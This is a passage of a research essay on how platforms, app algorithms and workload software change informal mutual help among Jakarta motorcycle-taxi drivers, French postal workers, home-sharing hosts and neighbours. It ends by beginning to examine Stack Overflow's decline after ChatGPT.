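Qadri's evidence comes mostly from people at base camps, so it largely leaves out drivers who belong to no group. Her account of the old ranks relies on a few interviews, conducted after the apps had already taken much of the ranks' business. Mutual aid can clearly thrive under algorithmic management, but it is less clear that there is more of it than before.

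According to MIT GOV/LAB, algorithmic matching ended at least one informal practice, the queue at the ranks, which had meant that drivers in the same group earned similar amounts. Drivers now use the word *gacor* for an account that receives a steady stream of orders for no clear reason. They can still help a less fortunate friend with advice or money, but they can no longer give that friend their turn.

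Drivers also share advice on manipulating the app. One driver, Kejo, wanted fewer food deliveries in the rainy season, so he rejected them for a week until the app began sending him passengers. Other drivers sell this "account therapy" as a service. Apps that fake a phone's location, which have more than half a million downloads, can make drivers appear to be working when they are resting, or to be in a busy area when they are elsewhere. These tricks help the drivers who use them but may divert orders from drivers who follow the rules.

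### Whether drivers gained help or took on a cost

Suppose a group has 50 members, and on average one of them has an accident each month that costs 500,000 rupiah. If every member pays 10,000 rupiah a month into a pool, the driver who has the accident does not have to find the whole sum alone. This makes the drivers better off, but together they still pay for every accident. If Gojek or Grab would otherwise have paid, the pool saves the company 500,000 rupiah a month. If nobody else would have paid, the pool benefits only the drivers.

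Many drivers seem to have had no realistic source of help other than their groups. Qadri found that they expected little from the government or from the companies, which treat them as partners rather than employees. But the groups also benefit the companies. MIT GOV/LAB reports that members taught each other how to buy and use smartphones, and that some would not trust a new function in the app until they had checked with their group. It concludes that the move to app-based transport happened partly because of these groups. In *Drivers of Disruption*, Qadri (2022) calls drivers' relationships "scaffolding for platformization", meaning that the companies' business partly depends on them.

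In *Property Power* (2021), Qadri summarises her survey of 350 drivers in Jakarta during the pandemic, in May 2020. Most of them received extensive information, help with work and emotional support through networks they already had. The amount of support varied with how their group had been organised before the pandemic and how much they had taken part in it. Active members may have earned more help, or sociable people may both take part more and find help more easily. Either way, a driver who had kept away from the groups could not count on them in an emergency the way an insured employee could count on a policy.

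By contrast, a Gojek-branded page in The Jakarta Post (2020) describes a survey in which 89% of Gojek's drivers had received social and financial support from the company, 21% from customers and only 5% from fellow drivers. Gojek had an obvious interest in these figures, but the two surveys may not conflict. Qadri's summary concerns advice, practical help and encouragement, whereas the Gojek figures refer to social and financial support. Drivers whose incomes had all collapsed at once could still answer each other's questions, but few would have had money to spare. Some groups did find outside money, including one that used anonymous donations to provide free COVID-19 tests in July 2021 (The Jakarta Post, *The group of ojol drivers uniting to help the less fortunate*, 2021).

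The groups have also won concessions. Drivers used to pay for parking when they collected food orders. After a campaign, Gojek began charging customers instead at selected malls and offices. The company sends representatives to base camps to discuss upcoming changes. It has given some group leaders side jobs and early access to new features, which the Pulitzer Center article describes as buying their allegiance. Members may find it harder to trust advice from a leader who also has reason to please the company.

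More recent surveys suggest that many drivers would welcome formal protection. Tenggara Strategics' *Survey on the perceptions of ojol drivers in the Greater Jakarta area*, based on telephone interviews with 1,052 active drivers in September 2025, found that 54% would accept a 20% commission if it came with benefits such as health or accident insurance and help with motorcycle maintenance. The groups already try to provide these things. The finding suggests that mutual aid has not removed the demand for something more dependable, though it does not show that the groups help badly.

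Drivers also have less money of their own. The Indonesian think tank IDEAS surveyed 1,018 drivers across the country in December 2025 (Putra, 2026). *Operational costs cut Indonesia's ride-hailing drivers income to just $95* (Suhartadi, 2026) reports that IDEAS put drivers' average net income at 1.7 million rupiah a month, down from 2.9 million in 2023. If incomes in Jakarta have also fallen by something like 40%, drivers' groups there will have more members in need and less money to share among them.

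## French postal rounds timed by software, and the doorstep visit

Jakarta's drivers have time to help one another because they wait, unpaid, between orders. French postal workers spend most of their day on the move, and much of their informal help went to residents. They chatted briefly at the gate, explained a bill or asked about somebody's health. Since about 2005 the national postal company, La Poste, has used software to predict how long each round should take, without counting any of that help. The company adds streets to rounds that are predicted to take less than a full day.

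### When one worker kept the same round

In *La tournée des facteurs*, Demazière and Mercier (2003) describe postal work they observed in 2001 at two delivery centres in the outer suburbs of Paris. Twice a year, each centre held a "sale of districts", where workers claimed vacant rounds in order of seniority and colleagues applauded newcomers who got their first round. Workers could then keep a round for as long as they wanted, barring serious misconduct.

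Most contact with residents was brief, such as a wave across the street, a handshake or a compliment on the flowers in a window. Occasionally, workers withdrew cash for people, wrote letters from dictation, explained official forms or brought bread. Some broke the rules by signing for a registered letter themselves, to spare a frail person the trip to the post office. They did this only for people whose circumstances they knew.

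Regular workers also kept a notebook for whoever replaced them. In it they might note a letter box hidden in a hedge, a disabled resident who needed the post brought indoors, or a white cloth on a gate that meant "please ring". This is local practical knowledge in Scott's sense, and La Poste set no rules for writing it down.

This account risks romanticising the rounds. Demazière and Mercier rarely saw the bigger favours and did not survey residents, some of whom were out when the post came. Workers also had a financial reason to be friendly, because they sold residents calendars every year for their own profit, and some made more than €4,500. Newcomers spent at least a year covering for absent colleagues on rounds they barely knew, and some got back after 4 pm, whereas most workers finished between 12:30 and 2 pm.

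Postal workers finished for the day when they got back from their rounds, whatever the time. A worker who knew every shortcut could therefore spend the time saved with residents, or go home early. La Poste already estimated how long each round should take, and every one to five years an inspector came along with a stopwatch. These estimates left out conversation, but they had little effect on the hours people actually worked.

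### How the software times a round

The sociologist Nicolas Jounin (2017) used archives to trace how La Poste gave up the stopwatch. He compares the change to a paediatrician who stops weighing a child and instead works out its weight from the parent's account of its meals. The software, which goes by names such as Metod and GéoRoute, combines three kinds of data:

- a simplified map of the round, with distances, addresses and letter boxes
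- an estimate of the average amount of mail for each address
- standard speeds and times, which head office sets for the whole country

Some of the standard times, from a 1994 study, are public. They are given in centiminutes, or hundredths of a minute. The standard speed for a car is 7.32 km/h where there are roughly five addresses per 100 metres. The standard time for a driver at an address with three to nine letter boxes is 52.37 centiminutes, not counting the letters. Putting one letter into a box in a bank of nine to twelve adds 3.78 centiminutes.

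Suppose a driver has 100 metres of street with five small apartment buildings. Each building has nine boxes and gets six letters. If the published time per letter also applies to drivers, the calculation is:

| Task | Calculation | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100 m at 7.32 km/h | 49 seconds |
| Stopping | 5 × 52.37 centiminutes | 2 min 37 s |
| Delivering letters | 30 × 3.78 centiminutes | 1 min 8 s |
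| Total | | 4 min 34 s |

A one-minute conversation at one of the five buildings would make this stretch take 22% longer than predicted. Halving the mail would cut the time by only 34 seconds, or 12%, because the worker still has to drive down the street and stop at every door.

The standard stop may include a little time for greetings, since the 1994 figures came from timing real workers, but nobody can check. La Poste timed an unstated number of rounds at 20 offices over a few weeks in winter, and its study gives neither the raw timings nor the method that turned them into single figures. Local managers told sceptical workers that the calculations were scientific. Staff safety committees challenged the standards, and from 2015 courts ordered the company to produce its evidence. La Poste replied that it had lost everything except a few incomplete documents.

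La Poste commissioned the standard times to work out what each letter cost to deliver, not to design rounds. Its regulators needed to know that cost as the postal market opened to competition. A 1999 company guide still described the times as only indicative. The 2005 edition made them the basis for designing rounds and told planners they could now reorganise a centre without accompanying anyone on their round.

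In 1983 the company's own analysts explained that an earlier attempt to split the job into elementary tasks had failed because it left out things that nobody could turn into parameters, such as contact with customers. They instead built a statistical model of whole rounds, from a sample of 1,620, and intended it as a check on the inspectors. They also found that delivery time did not rise in proportion to distance, so adding up times for separate stretches of street, as the software now does, would give the wrong total.

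### Owing time before the round begins

If the predicted time is shorter than the regulation working day, the worker "owes" La Poste the difference. For example, if the prediction is six and a half hours and the working day is seven, the worker owes 30 minutes, enough for six or seven more stretches like the one in the table. If the old round actually took seven and a half hours, and the extra streets take as long as predicted, the worker now needs eight hours.

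Postal workers must normally deliver all of the day's mail before they come back, so the extra hour lengthens their working day. In a post office with fixed opening hours, a bad estimate leads to longer queues instead, and the employer bears the consequences. Jounin reports that La Poste did not ordinarily record or pay for the overtime on rounds. Managers treated the prediction as proof that the round fitted into the day, so they attributed late returns to slow workers. The company came under formal criminal investigation for undeclared work.

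In 2001, a regular worker who knew a round well had free minutes to talk with residents on the doorstep. Once the company treats spare minutes as time owed to it, it can fill them by adding streets to the round. Workers who want to get home on time then have to speed up or leave something out, and conversation is the easiest thing to leave out because residents seldom file a complaint about missing it.

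*Postmen in the storm* (Bouffartigue and Bouteiller, 2019) links many local disputes to a new midday break, later finishing times and the end of the right to leave when the round was done. Christophe Bouillon, a member of parliament, complained about the break and the software in a written question to the government, *Logiciel GéoRoute et pause méridienne à La Poste*. He said that the software left out streets and misjudged times. The unpaid 45-minute break replaced a paid one of 15 to 20 minutes, taken after sorting the mail and before setting out, when workers who did not hurry off could talk to colleagues.

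### Five weeks undercover

Jounin later took a job as a postal worker without telling the recruiter or his colleagues that he was a sociologist. In *Going postal*, the sociologist Nadège Vezinat (2023) reviews in detail his 2021 book about the job, *Le caché de la Poste*. The centre reorganised its rounds a week after Jounin arrived. From then on, he started at 6:30 am and finished between 3 and 4:30 pm, an hour and a half to three hours late, with no break for coffee or lunch. To save time, he stopped ringing doorbells for registered letters.

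That shortcut matters because a registered letter is one of the few items that require a worker to meet the resident. He also tried another arrangement, in which colleagues prepared the letters and he only delivered them, but it made the day more repetitive and tiring.

His late finishes are weaker evidence against the software because he was new, and newcomers in 2001, when rounds were timed by stopwatch, also came back after 4 pm, one of them at 5:20. According to Vezinat, the predicted time did not match the regular worker's time on the round either, which is stronger evidence.

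Hurry and unfamiliarity probably also make it harder to notice that an elderly resident is unwell. Closed shutters are worrying only to a worker who knows that they are usually open by ten. A replacement doesn't know this, and a regular worker who is an hour behind may notice but not stop. This is an inference from how the work is organised. Jounin's account supports the point about hurry, and Demazière and Mercier's supports the point about familiarity, but neither includes a count of illnesses that workers caught or missed.

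Vezinat praises Jounin's book for showing that La Poste discounts what its workers say about their own rounds, but she disputes his suggestion that management may overload rounds deliberately to demoralise people and get them to leave. She thinks this overstates managers' intent, and instead sees a vicious circle in which people leave, rounds go uncovered, the work gets harder for those who remain, and more people leave. She also objects that he sets bosses against workers and overlooks the middle managers caught between them, many of them former postal workers. Her other objection is that he relies on one centre, where in five weeks he happened to see both a reorganisation and a visit from a labour inspector, and does not explain why he chose it or why he left.

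Her alternative is more plausible than a long-term plan to exhaust staff, and it makes the lost records easier to understand, since a company with such a plan would presumably have kept them. It does not make the predicted times any more accurate. When Jounin went back a year later, he found that the effects of the reorganisation had faded, which suggests that people had found ways to cope, but does not show whether the doorstep conversations came back.

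### Software, falling mail and staff turnover

La Poste has a serious case for changing its rounds. *Aux avant-postes du lien social* (2026), a report by the French think tank Institut Sapiens in partnership with the company, says the number of letters fell from about 18 billion in 2008 to 6 billion in 2024. Mail's share of the group's revenue fell from 70% in 1990 to 15% in 2024. The public services the state requires La Poste to provide, including delivery six days a week, cost it about €1.2 billion a year after compensation. The government defended the company on similar grounds in its 2019 answer to Bouillon, and added that the new rounds did not threaten daily delivery.

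Timing rounds by stopwatch had also caused problems. Workers disputed the inspectors' judgements, while managers suspected the inspectors, who were often former postal workers, of being too lenient. A common standard could in principle have been fairer to newcomers, who used to get the rounds senior staff did not want.

The decline in mail also reduces contact on its own. Six billion letters a year is roughly one letter every two days for each of the 44.2 million letter boxes, assuming about 300 delivery days. At the 2008 volume, the same boxes would have received more than one a day. Much of the mail goes to businesses, so many households get even less. A worker with nothing to deliver has no reason to walk up the path. Parcels make up for some of this, because people often have to come to the door for them.

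But less mail should also have given workers slightly more time on each street, as the 12% saving in the example shows. La Poste took that time back by cutting rounds. By 2017 it had abolished about 15,000 of its 70,000 rounds, so each remaining one had to cover about 27% more ground on average, before counting new addresses. According to Jounin, managers turned to the software because they had to redraw all the country's rounds at once when France introduced the 35-hour week, and because they expected mail to fall. They could also have lengthened rounds using stopwatches, but that would have taken longer, and an inspector would at least have seen the street.

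Staff turnover is partly a separate cause and partly a result of the other two. People retire or move regardless of the software. But according to Vezinat, centres also reorganise about every two years, which takes familiar streets away from workers who stay, and overloaded rounds drive others out.

The evidence does not show what percentage of the decline in contact each cause explains. Falling mail probably did most to reduce contact, since it removed both the money that paid for the rounds and many of the reasons to stop. The software probably made the cuts faster, more thorough and harder to argue with, and turnover then weakened the remaining ties between postal workers and residents. Because La Poste reorganises one centre at a time while mail falls everywhere, researchers could get a better answer by asking residents how often they speak to their postal worker and comparing centres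 that have just reorganised with similar ones that have not.

### Selling the visit

In 2016 La Poste began selling some of this contact under the name *Veiller sur mes parents* ("watching over my parents"). A customer, often a son or daughter who lives far away, pays for a postal worker to call on an elderly person. According to The Connexion's *Posties will keep an eye on older people*, the worker was to drop in for a chat and then message the family by smartphone.

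When Jounin did the job, a visit counted for six minutes, longer than the calculation above allows for five apartment buildings, so the service does put time for conversation back into the working day. But in a passage that Vezinat quotes, Jounin writes that a worker with a talkative customer is "either 'drawn in' or compelled to be impolite", and falls short either way. The regular workers of 2001 could let one conversation run on and skip the next. Jounin also lists the service among the new tasks whose workload the company estimated poorly, so even the paid minutes may be too few.

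La Poste's early prices ran from €39.90 a month for one visit a week (about €9 a visit) to €139.90 for six a week (about €5 a visit), according to a French press article reproduced in Ankara University's *Les personnes âgées et la société*. By May 2022, La Poste (2022) was advertising visits from €19.90 a month, or €9.95 after a tax credit, though the price may have changed since. In January 2025, La Poste's *Services seniors* (2025) listed remote alarms under the same brand at €25.90 to €33.90 a month before the credit.

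Besides payment, La Poste's *Conditions Générales de Vente* (2025), the terms of sale in force from October 2025, require that the person visited agree to the visits, be able to open the door and live somewhere a vehicle can reach. The company can end the contract if the person becomes too frail to meet these conditions or if the home is too unsanitary. A customer who pays for a parent's or grandparent's visits gets the tax credit only if that relative is eligible for the state allowance for loss of independence, and someone who pays for an old neighbour's visits gets no credit. The company accepts no liability if circumstances beyond the worker's control prevent the worker from raising an alert.

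These are reasonable terms for a business, but they exclude some of the people who most need somebody to notice them. A worker who knows a street may worry about a resident who has no children, would never subscribe and can no longer get to the door. But informal attention was never guaranteed, because it depended on the worker's temperament and the resident's charm. A subscriber is entitled to a visit regardless of either person's mood. Charging for visits may also make workers less willing to call for free, as experiments have found with other kinds of favour.

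Some customers are delighted with the visits. The Connexion's *La Poste staff will check up on your relatives* reports that a woman in Australia arranged them for her father, who was in his nineties and lived in south-west France, and that he enjoyed the company. La Poste announced in July 2026, in *Maintien a domicile*, that the service had reached nearly 50,000 people in ten years. That figure is the company's own, and it does not show whether people who had visits were less lonely or got help sooner than similar people who did not. The customer La Poste describes had broken her hip in her kitchen and called for help by pressing an alarm bracelet, with no postal worker involved.

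The service is also small. Postal workers make about 300 calls a day for it, including those to check and maintain alarms. La Poste runs 40,125 rounds a day, so there is about one call for every 134 rounds.

The company's supporters put a much higher value on the unpaid kind of contact. To estimate it, Institut Sapiens assumes that 5% of passes by a letter box lead to some human interaction, which would mean 660 million interactions a year. The 5% is a guess, as the report makes clear. It amounts to about 55 contacts on an average round, which would take nearly 28 minutes at half a minute each. The think tank wants La Poste to measure these contacts to show their value. Including the 28 minutes when calculating the time for a round would help at least as much.

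## Hosts, guests and neighbours on home-sharing platforms

La Poste charges for visits that some residents used to get for free, and home-sharing platforms have done something similar with overnight stays. Couchsurfing and Airbnb allow a closer comparison because they arrange much the same kind of stay on different terms. Couchsurfing, which launched in 2004, lets travellers ask strangers for a free place to sleep and forbids hosts to charge, while guests on Airbnb, founded in 2008, pay for their stay. Hosts and guests can review each other afterwards on both platforms.

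Free hospitality comes with its own expectations. Many Airbnb hosts would be happy with a guest who was rarely around and kept to themselves, but Skift's *Has CouchSurfing become a victim of its own success?* (2013) describes Florian, a 44-year-old German host who felt used because his guest came and went for a week, returned late at night and hardly spoke to him.

### What Airbnb counts

Airbnb gives its best-scoring hosts the title of Superhost. Airbnb's *What's required to be a Superhost* lists four requirements, which the company checks every three months against the previous 12 months:

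| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Stays | At least 10 reservations, or 3 that total at least 100 nights |
| Response rate | At least 90% |
| Cancellations | Less than 1%, with exceptions for major disruptions and other valid reasons |
| Overall rating | At least 4.8 out of 5 |

Superhosts get a badge and "added visibility" on the site. Airbnb's *How to become a Superhost* defines the response rate as the share of new enquiries a host answers within 24 hours. It lists the rating under the heading "Prioritise hospitality".

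These thresholds leave little room for error. A host with ten reviews can keep a 4.8 average with two four-star ratings or one three-star rating, if all the others are five stars. According to Airbnb's *Superhost*, hosts with fewer than 100 reservations a year cannot cancel once and keep the badge. A host who cancels because an old friend suddenly needs the spare room can therefore lose it, unless Airbnb accepts the reason.

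None of the four measures counts conversation, but a guest who enjoyed an evening with the host may well give five stars. *Social Interactions or Business Transactions?* (Quattrone, Nocera and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which 95% of Airbnb properties averaged above 4.5 stars, while the average on TripAdvisor was 3.8. It also cites a suspicion that guests who have socialised with their hosts leave complaints out of their reviews. If so, hosts who want better ratings have a reason to be friendly, and their friendliness makes the ratings a less reliable guide to the room.

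Airbnb has designed its search ranking and pricing tools around bookings. *Applying Deep Learning to Airbnb Search* (Haldar et al., 2019), written by Airbnb engineers, describes training the ranking to favour listings that guests are likely to book. *Customized Regression Model for Airbnb Dynamic Pricing* (Ye et al., 2018) describes a tool that estimates the chance of a booking for each night and then suggests a price. In the versions described, a good conversation over breakfast would affect the results only if it led to more bookings. Both tools have probably changed since.

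### What payment changes

Community Data Science Collective's *What we lose when we move from social to market exchange* summarises a 2018 study by Maximilian Klein and colleagues, who interviewed people who had used both Airbnb and Couchsurfing, where guests stay for free, and then compared public data from the two sites. Interviewees thought that paying guests were entitled to a better room, and some had hosted only on Couchsurfing because they thought their homes weren't good enough for Airbnb. American cities with higher house prices also had more Airbnb hosts per head and slightly fewer Couchsurfing hosts. Charging for stays may therefore exclude poorer hosts, who have a sofa to offer but no spare bedroom.

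Payment also seemed to change who had to please whom. On Couchsurfing, guests had to persuade a host to take them in, and they wrote warmer reviews than they received. On Airbnb, hosts wrote the warmer reviews. Some interviewees welcomed this shift in power because a traveller in an unfamiliar city is often vulnerable.

Interviewing people who use both sites makes it less likely that the differences simply reflect two kinds of people. The differences could still reflect what people want from a particular trip, because the same person may choose Couchsurfing when they want company and Airbnb when they mainly want a place to sleep.

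Money can also make it easier to be sociable. For *Monetizing Network Hospitality*, Ikkala and Lampinen (2015) interviewed twelve Airbnb hosts, who had both financial and social reasons for hosting. Charging helped them control how many requests they got, choose guests who suited them and have the kind of contact they wanted. Florian's guest owed him company because there was no other way to repay him. A paying guest owes the host nothing more, so they can talk if they both want to. But all twelve hosts had chosen to host for money, so the study cannot show how many other people the money put off.

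Couchsurfing also requires more trust than Airbnb. *Value Co-creation in Non-profit Accommodation Platforms* points out that an Airbnb host can recover some costs through the guest's credit card, whereas Couchsurfing members have to learn to trust each other. Relying on trust may produce closer relationships, but it also leaves members with less protection when that trust is misplaced.

### Fewer words about people

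Quattrone and colleagues looked for changes in contact by analysing 3.2 million English-language Airbnb reviews from six cities in Britain, the United States and Australia. They paid people online to label the themes of sentences from a sample of reviews, then picked out the words typical of each theme. A program added words that appeared in similar contexts. The resulting dictionary had 287 "business" words, such as "clean" and "located", and 68 "social" words, such as "friendly", "chat" and "dinner".

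In London, social words fell from 3.5% of review text in 2011 to 1.9% in 2019, while business words rose from 14% to 17.5%. The other five cities showed the same trends. Airbnb charged for stays throughout, so the introduction of payment cannot explain the decline in social words. A shift from spare rooms to whole homes cannot fully explain it either, because their share also fell within each type of letting.

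This seems to be partly because different people became hosts. The earliest hosts kept receiving more sociable reviews than those who joined later. Reviews were also less sociable in neighbourhoods with many listings. The number of listings could be the cause, but those neighbourhoods also tend to be tourist areas, where guests may spend less time indoors with their hosts.

The dictionary is a rough measure of hospitality. It classes "welcoming", "helpful" and "accommodating" as business words, and in London that group of words became more common until about 2015, then levelled off. It counts "husband" and "wife" as social words, even when a reviewer is only mentioning who came on the trip. The study is good evidence that guests wrote less about people and more about flats, but it is less clear how much less they talked to their hosts. *Systematic framework to assess social impacts of sharing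 platforms*, a review of research, points out that Airbnb can build ties only where host and guest meet.

### Couchsurfing after 2011

Couchsurfing ran for years largely on volunteers, who staffed its help desk, translated the site and handled disputes. In 2011 the American tax authorities refused it charitable status. *Managing a non-profit hospitality platform conversion* describes how its founders then moved it into a for-profit company and raised $7.6 million from investors, and another $15 million in 2012; stays remained free.

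According to Skift's *Couchsurfing nearly doubles its community but risks losing loyal users in rebranding* (2012), membership grew from 3,075,160 in August 2011 to 5,454,970 in November 2012. It later reached 7 million. Meanwhile, the new management closed or outsourced most of the volunteer teams and replaced or removed most of the city groups, where members had gathered local advice. In 2013 it ended the programme for "ambassadors", volunteers who looked after local communities, and asked them to reapply under terms that included measuring their activity. One ambassador, Shelly, refused to be "measured and judged" to keep what she considered a fairly meaningless badge.

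The evidence for the ambassadors' anger comes from 836 posts in their discussion group. The researchers selected posts about the conversion, so the sample is better evidence of why people objected than of how many did. In *The Commodification of the Couch*, Schöpf surveyed 198 members he found through the site's forums. Of those who gave an opinion on the change to a for-profit company, 65% considered it negative or worrying and 5% positive. Ordinary members may have cared less. Input's *Paradise lost*, a history of the site, cites a doctoral thesis in which Jun-E Tan found that most users did not mind changes as long as the site stayed free.

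Long-standing members complained that newcomers only wanted a free bed. Schöpf's survey doesn't support this very well, since newer members reported similar motives and were about as active. But a platform can run short of hosts even if its members' motives don't change. Input reports that the surge of new users brought many travellers and relatively few hosts, so finding a host took longer.

Suppose a city has 100 hosts who can each take two guests a week, and 200 travellers ask for a bed each week. Every traveller finds a host. If the number of travellers doubles while the number of hosts rises to 110, membership grows by 70%, but only 55% of travellers find a host. Even if each traveller writes to only one host, the average host gets about 3.6 requests a week instead of 2, and has to turn some down.

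*The profit incentives of Couchsurfing™* describes how the site may have added to the burden on popular hosts. Users who had not paid to verify their identity could send only ten messages a week, so they wrote to hosts with many references, who seemed most likely to accept. Requests then went to a few people instead of spreading across the city. The article comes from Couchers, a non-profit rival, and gives no figures. If this account is right, displaying references steadily increased the work of the hosts who had been most generous.

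In May 2020 the company began charging most members $2.39 a month or $14.29 a year, and locked them out until they paid. It blamed the pandemic and later apologised for giving no warning. People who offered a free bed now had to pay the company for the chance to do so. Two days later, two friends decided to build Couchers. Input also reports new sign-ups at Trustroots, another non-profit site, which had more than 60,000 members. Lipsanen (2020), a host in Helsinki, notes in a 2025 revision of his blog post that both fees went up that year.

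Couchsurfing launched a completely rebuilt site in May 2026 and has more than 25 million registered members. That number is a poor guide to the state of the community because it may include people who stopped hosting years ago.

The site's troubles may also have had causes other than the change of ownership. Membership had already tripled between the end of 2009 and 2011, while Couchsurfing was still a non-profit. *The Four Deaths of Couchsurfing and the Changing Ecology of the Web* (2022) connects its struggles to the way much of the web became closed and commercial. People who only wanted a cheap room could also increasingly find one on Airbnb.

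### Telling payment, scores and numbers apart

Judging by the interviews with people who use both platforms, payment probably changes what hosts and guests expect of each other. But Couchsurfing got into difficulty even though every stay was free, so payment between host and guest is not the only danger to a hospitality network.

The evidence on scoring is much weaker. Airbnb combines ratings with payment, and Couchsurfing has references without payment, but the two differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of a score. Comparing hosts who just reach the 4.8 average needed for the badge with hosts who just miss it would show the effect of the badge, but not the effect of knowing that every guest will rate them. To measure that, a platform would have to switch off ratings for some hosts chosen at random, much as researchers introduced a fine for late parents at only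 some day-care centres.

The effect of size alone is also hard to isolate. As Couchsurfing grew, it acquired new owners and lost its volunteer teams. As Airbnb grew, it attracted a different sort of host. In both cases, hospitality may have changed because there were more strangers or because the newcomers wanted something else.

### Neighbours in Boston

Neighbours neither pay nor leave reviews, so a flat that annoys all of them can keep a perfect rating. Even if every guest behaves well, neighbours may lose some of the everyday help they get from one another. A resident can hold a spare key for the people next door or notice a stranger trying their door handle, but a guest staying for a few days is unlikely to do either.

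In *Airbnb and neighborhood crime*, Ke, O'Brien and Heydari (2021) tested whether Airbnb affects crime by bringing in tourists or by weakening ties between residents. They expected tourists to affect crime at once, depending on how many came. They expected weaker ties to affect it later, depending on how widely short lets had spread through the neighbourhood's buildings.

They divided Boston into 168 census tracts of about 4,000 people each and counted emergency calls from 2011 onwards. For tract *i* in year *t*, their model was

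*Y*ᵢₜ = α + γ·*Airbnb*ᵢ,ₜ₋τ + δ·*X*ᵢₜ + ηᵢ + βₜ + error

where *Y* is the number of incidents per 1,000 residents, *X* is median income and τ is the lag in years. The term ηᵢ removes lasting differences between tracts, such as having a lot of bars, and βₜ removes changes that affect the whole city in a given year. What remains, γ, shows whether incidents rose more in tracts where Airbnb grew more. The table gives γ for violence, with an asterisk where the result is statistically significant at the 5% level.

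| One more... | Same year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| building in 100 with a listing | 0.328* | 0.546* | 0.553* |
| listing per 100 homes | 1.226 | 1.407* | 1.167* |
| review per 100 homes | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

If listings spread to another ten buildings in every hundred, the model predicts about 5.5 more violent incidents per 1,000 residents the following year, which is 19% of the average. Public disorder, such as drunkenness, did not rise with any of the measures. Conflict in private settings rose only with the share of buildings with listings, and only after two years. Ke and colleagues conclude that short lets probably weakened neighbourhoods' ability to prevent violence, and that the tourists themselves were not the problem.

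The link with violence is fairly strong, but the explanation is less certain. Reviews are an imprecise count of guests, and the estimate for them is too uncertain to rule out tourists as the cause. In the busiest tracts, which have about one review per home, the estimate is 3.7 more violent incidents per 1,000 residents, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to nearly 8. The delay is also unclear. The estimate for buildings rises from the same year to the next, but by less than the uncertainty in the figures, and then hardly changes. Tracts with many listings in one year also tend to have many in the next, so the three columns partly measure the same thing.

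Ke and colleagues also checked whether violence in one year was linked to Airbnb listings in later years, which would suggest that Airbnb was not the cause. Violence was linked to listings one year later, but not two years later. They argue that yearly data cannot cleanly separate one year from the next, and that their main results held after adjusting for changes in income, race and home ownership. Gentrification or some other trend could still have contributed to both listings and violence. The study's main limitation is that it did not measure whether neighbours knew or trusted one another.

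### London points to a different explanation

*The Promise and Perils of the Sharing Economy* (Lanfear and Kirk, 2025; first published in 2024) covers 4,835 small areas of London over 13 quarters between 2014 and 2018. Each additional active listing was associated with 0.03 more robberies, 0.04 more burglaries, 0.16 more thefts and 0.06 more violent offences per quarter. At that rate, an area with 100 listings would have about 16 more thefts a quarter than if it had none. Few areas have that many. The average is 11, according to the University of Cambridge, although one part of Soho reached 318, about 30% of its households.

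Lanfear and Kirk found that crime rose in the same quarter as Airbnb listings, with no appreciable effect in the next quarter. The link came mainly from whole homes rather than spare rooms, where a resident is still around to keep watch. They also used a survey of 48,093 Londoners to estimate "collective efficacy", meaning neighbours' trust in each other and expectation that others will step in when something is wrong. Collective efficacy did not explain the link between Airbnb and crime. They conclude that short lets increase crime mostly by creating opportunities for it, for example because guests carry valuables and leave flats empty.

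Airbnb called the research misleading and said it ignored a general rise in crime and seasonal peaks in travel, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Larger number of Airbnb rentals associated with higher crime rates* (2024). Lanfear and Kirk report that their results held up in a model with fixed effects for both area and time, which should remove any rise or seasonal pattern common to the whole city. Tourism that peaks in particular areas at particular times is harder to rule out.

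The studies in both cities found that crime rises with short lets, but they reached different conclusions about why. The London study has better evidence on the cause because it measured trust instead of inferring it from a delay. But a lag of one quarter is too short to detect ties that weaken over several years. Over longer periods, more listings were associated with lower collective efficacy, although the estimates were noisy. That result bears more directly on informal coordination than the crime figures do, since neighbours can stop looking out for each other even if crime doesn't rise.

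Every listing in both studies was paid for and open to review, so neither study can separate the effects of payment or scoring from the effect of the number of lettings. They can separate whole homes from rooms, at least in London. This difference seems to matter more to neighbours than payment does, since free exchanges of whole homes on the same scale would also fill a building with people who leave within days.

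Restrictions on short lets could provide a better test. Ke and colleagues mention an earlier study that used policy changes, but it compared whole cities, so it could not show what happened in particular neighbourhoods. *Mobility, Nonstationary Density, and Robbery Distribution in the Tourist Metropolis* links visitors to robbery in Barcelona and suggests that they weaken local ties, but it compares places at one time and cannot show that the visitors came first. Lanfear told The National (2024) that Barcelona would be interesting to watch because of its coming ban. If short lets mainly create opportunities for crime, crime should fall within months of the lets closing. If they weaken ties between neighbours, crime should take years to fall, because the new residents will first have to get to know one another.

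## Public question-and-answer sites after the arrival of AI assistants

Programmers also help strangers without pay on Stack Overflow, a website opened in 2008 where anyone can post or answer a programming question. This help leaves a public record, unlike keeping a spare key for a neighbour, so researchers could count it as people began taking their questions to AI systems instead.

### How a private question becomes a public answer

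Someone who posts a question on a programming question-and-answer site describes what went wrong and includes some code. Strangers suggest solutions, other users vote on them, and the asker can mark one as accepted. Two years later, someone with the same problem finds the page through a search engine, perhaps with a comment warning that the solution fails in newer versions. Most askers probably just wanted their own program to work, and the public stock of answers grew as a by-product.

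Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* that the people who answer also gain, because they sharpen their skills and build a reputation. Few people answer regularly. Of the 926,739 people who posted in the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about 95% posted fewer than ten times, and only 2.2% posted ten or more times and mainly wrote answers.

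AI assistants optimise speed and success for each asker. Suppose writing a public question and dealing with the replies takes 30 minutes, and an AI assistant gives an equally good answer in two. The asker saves 28 minutes. If the public page would have saved 100 later visitors one minute each, those visitors lose 100 minutes in total, but the asker has no reason to take that loss into account. As with the tenants' laundry app, each person gains by switching and bears little of the loss.

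Those later visitors lose nothing if they also ask an AI system and get a good answer. How much harm the switch does therefore depends on how well AI systems can answer questions that nobody has answered in public.

### A quarter fewer posts within six months

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) gives the first strong estimate of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow. Weekly questions and answers on the site had already fallen from roughly 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed part of an older decline to ChatGPT. The paper instead compares Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were mathematics forums, because the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. The others were the Russian-language Stack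 Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China.

For posts on site *p* in week *t*, their model was

log(*posts*ₚₜ) = αₚ + λₜ + β·*Treated*ₚₜ + error

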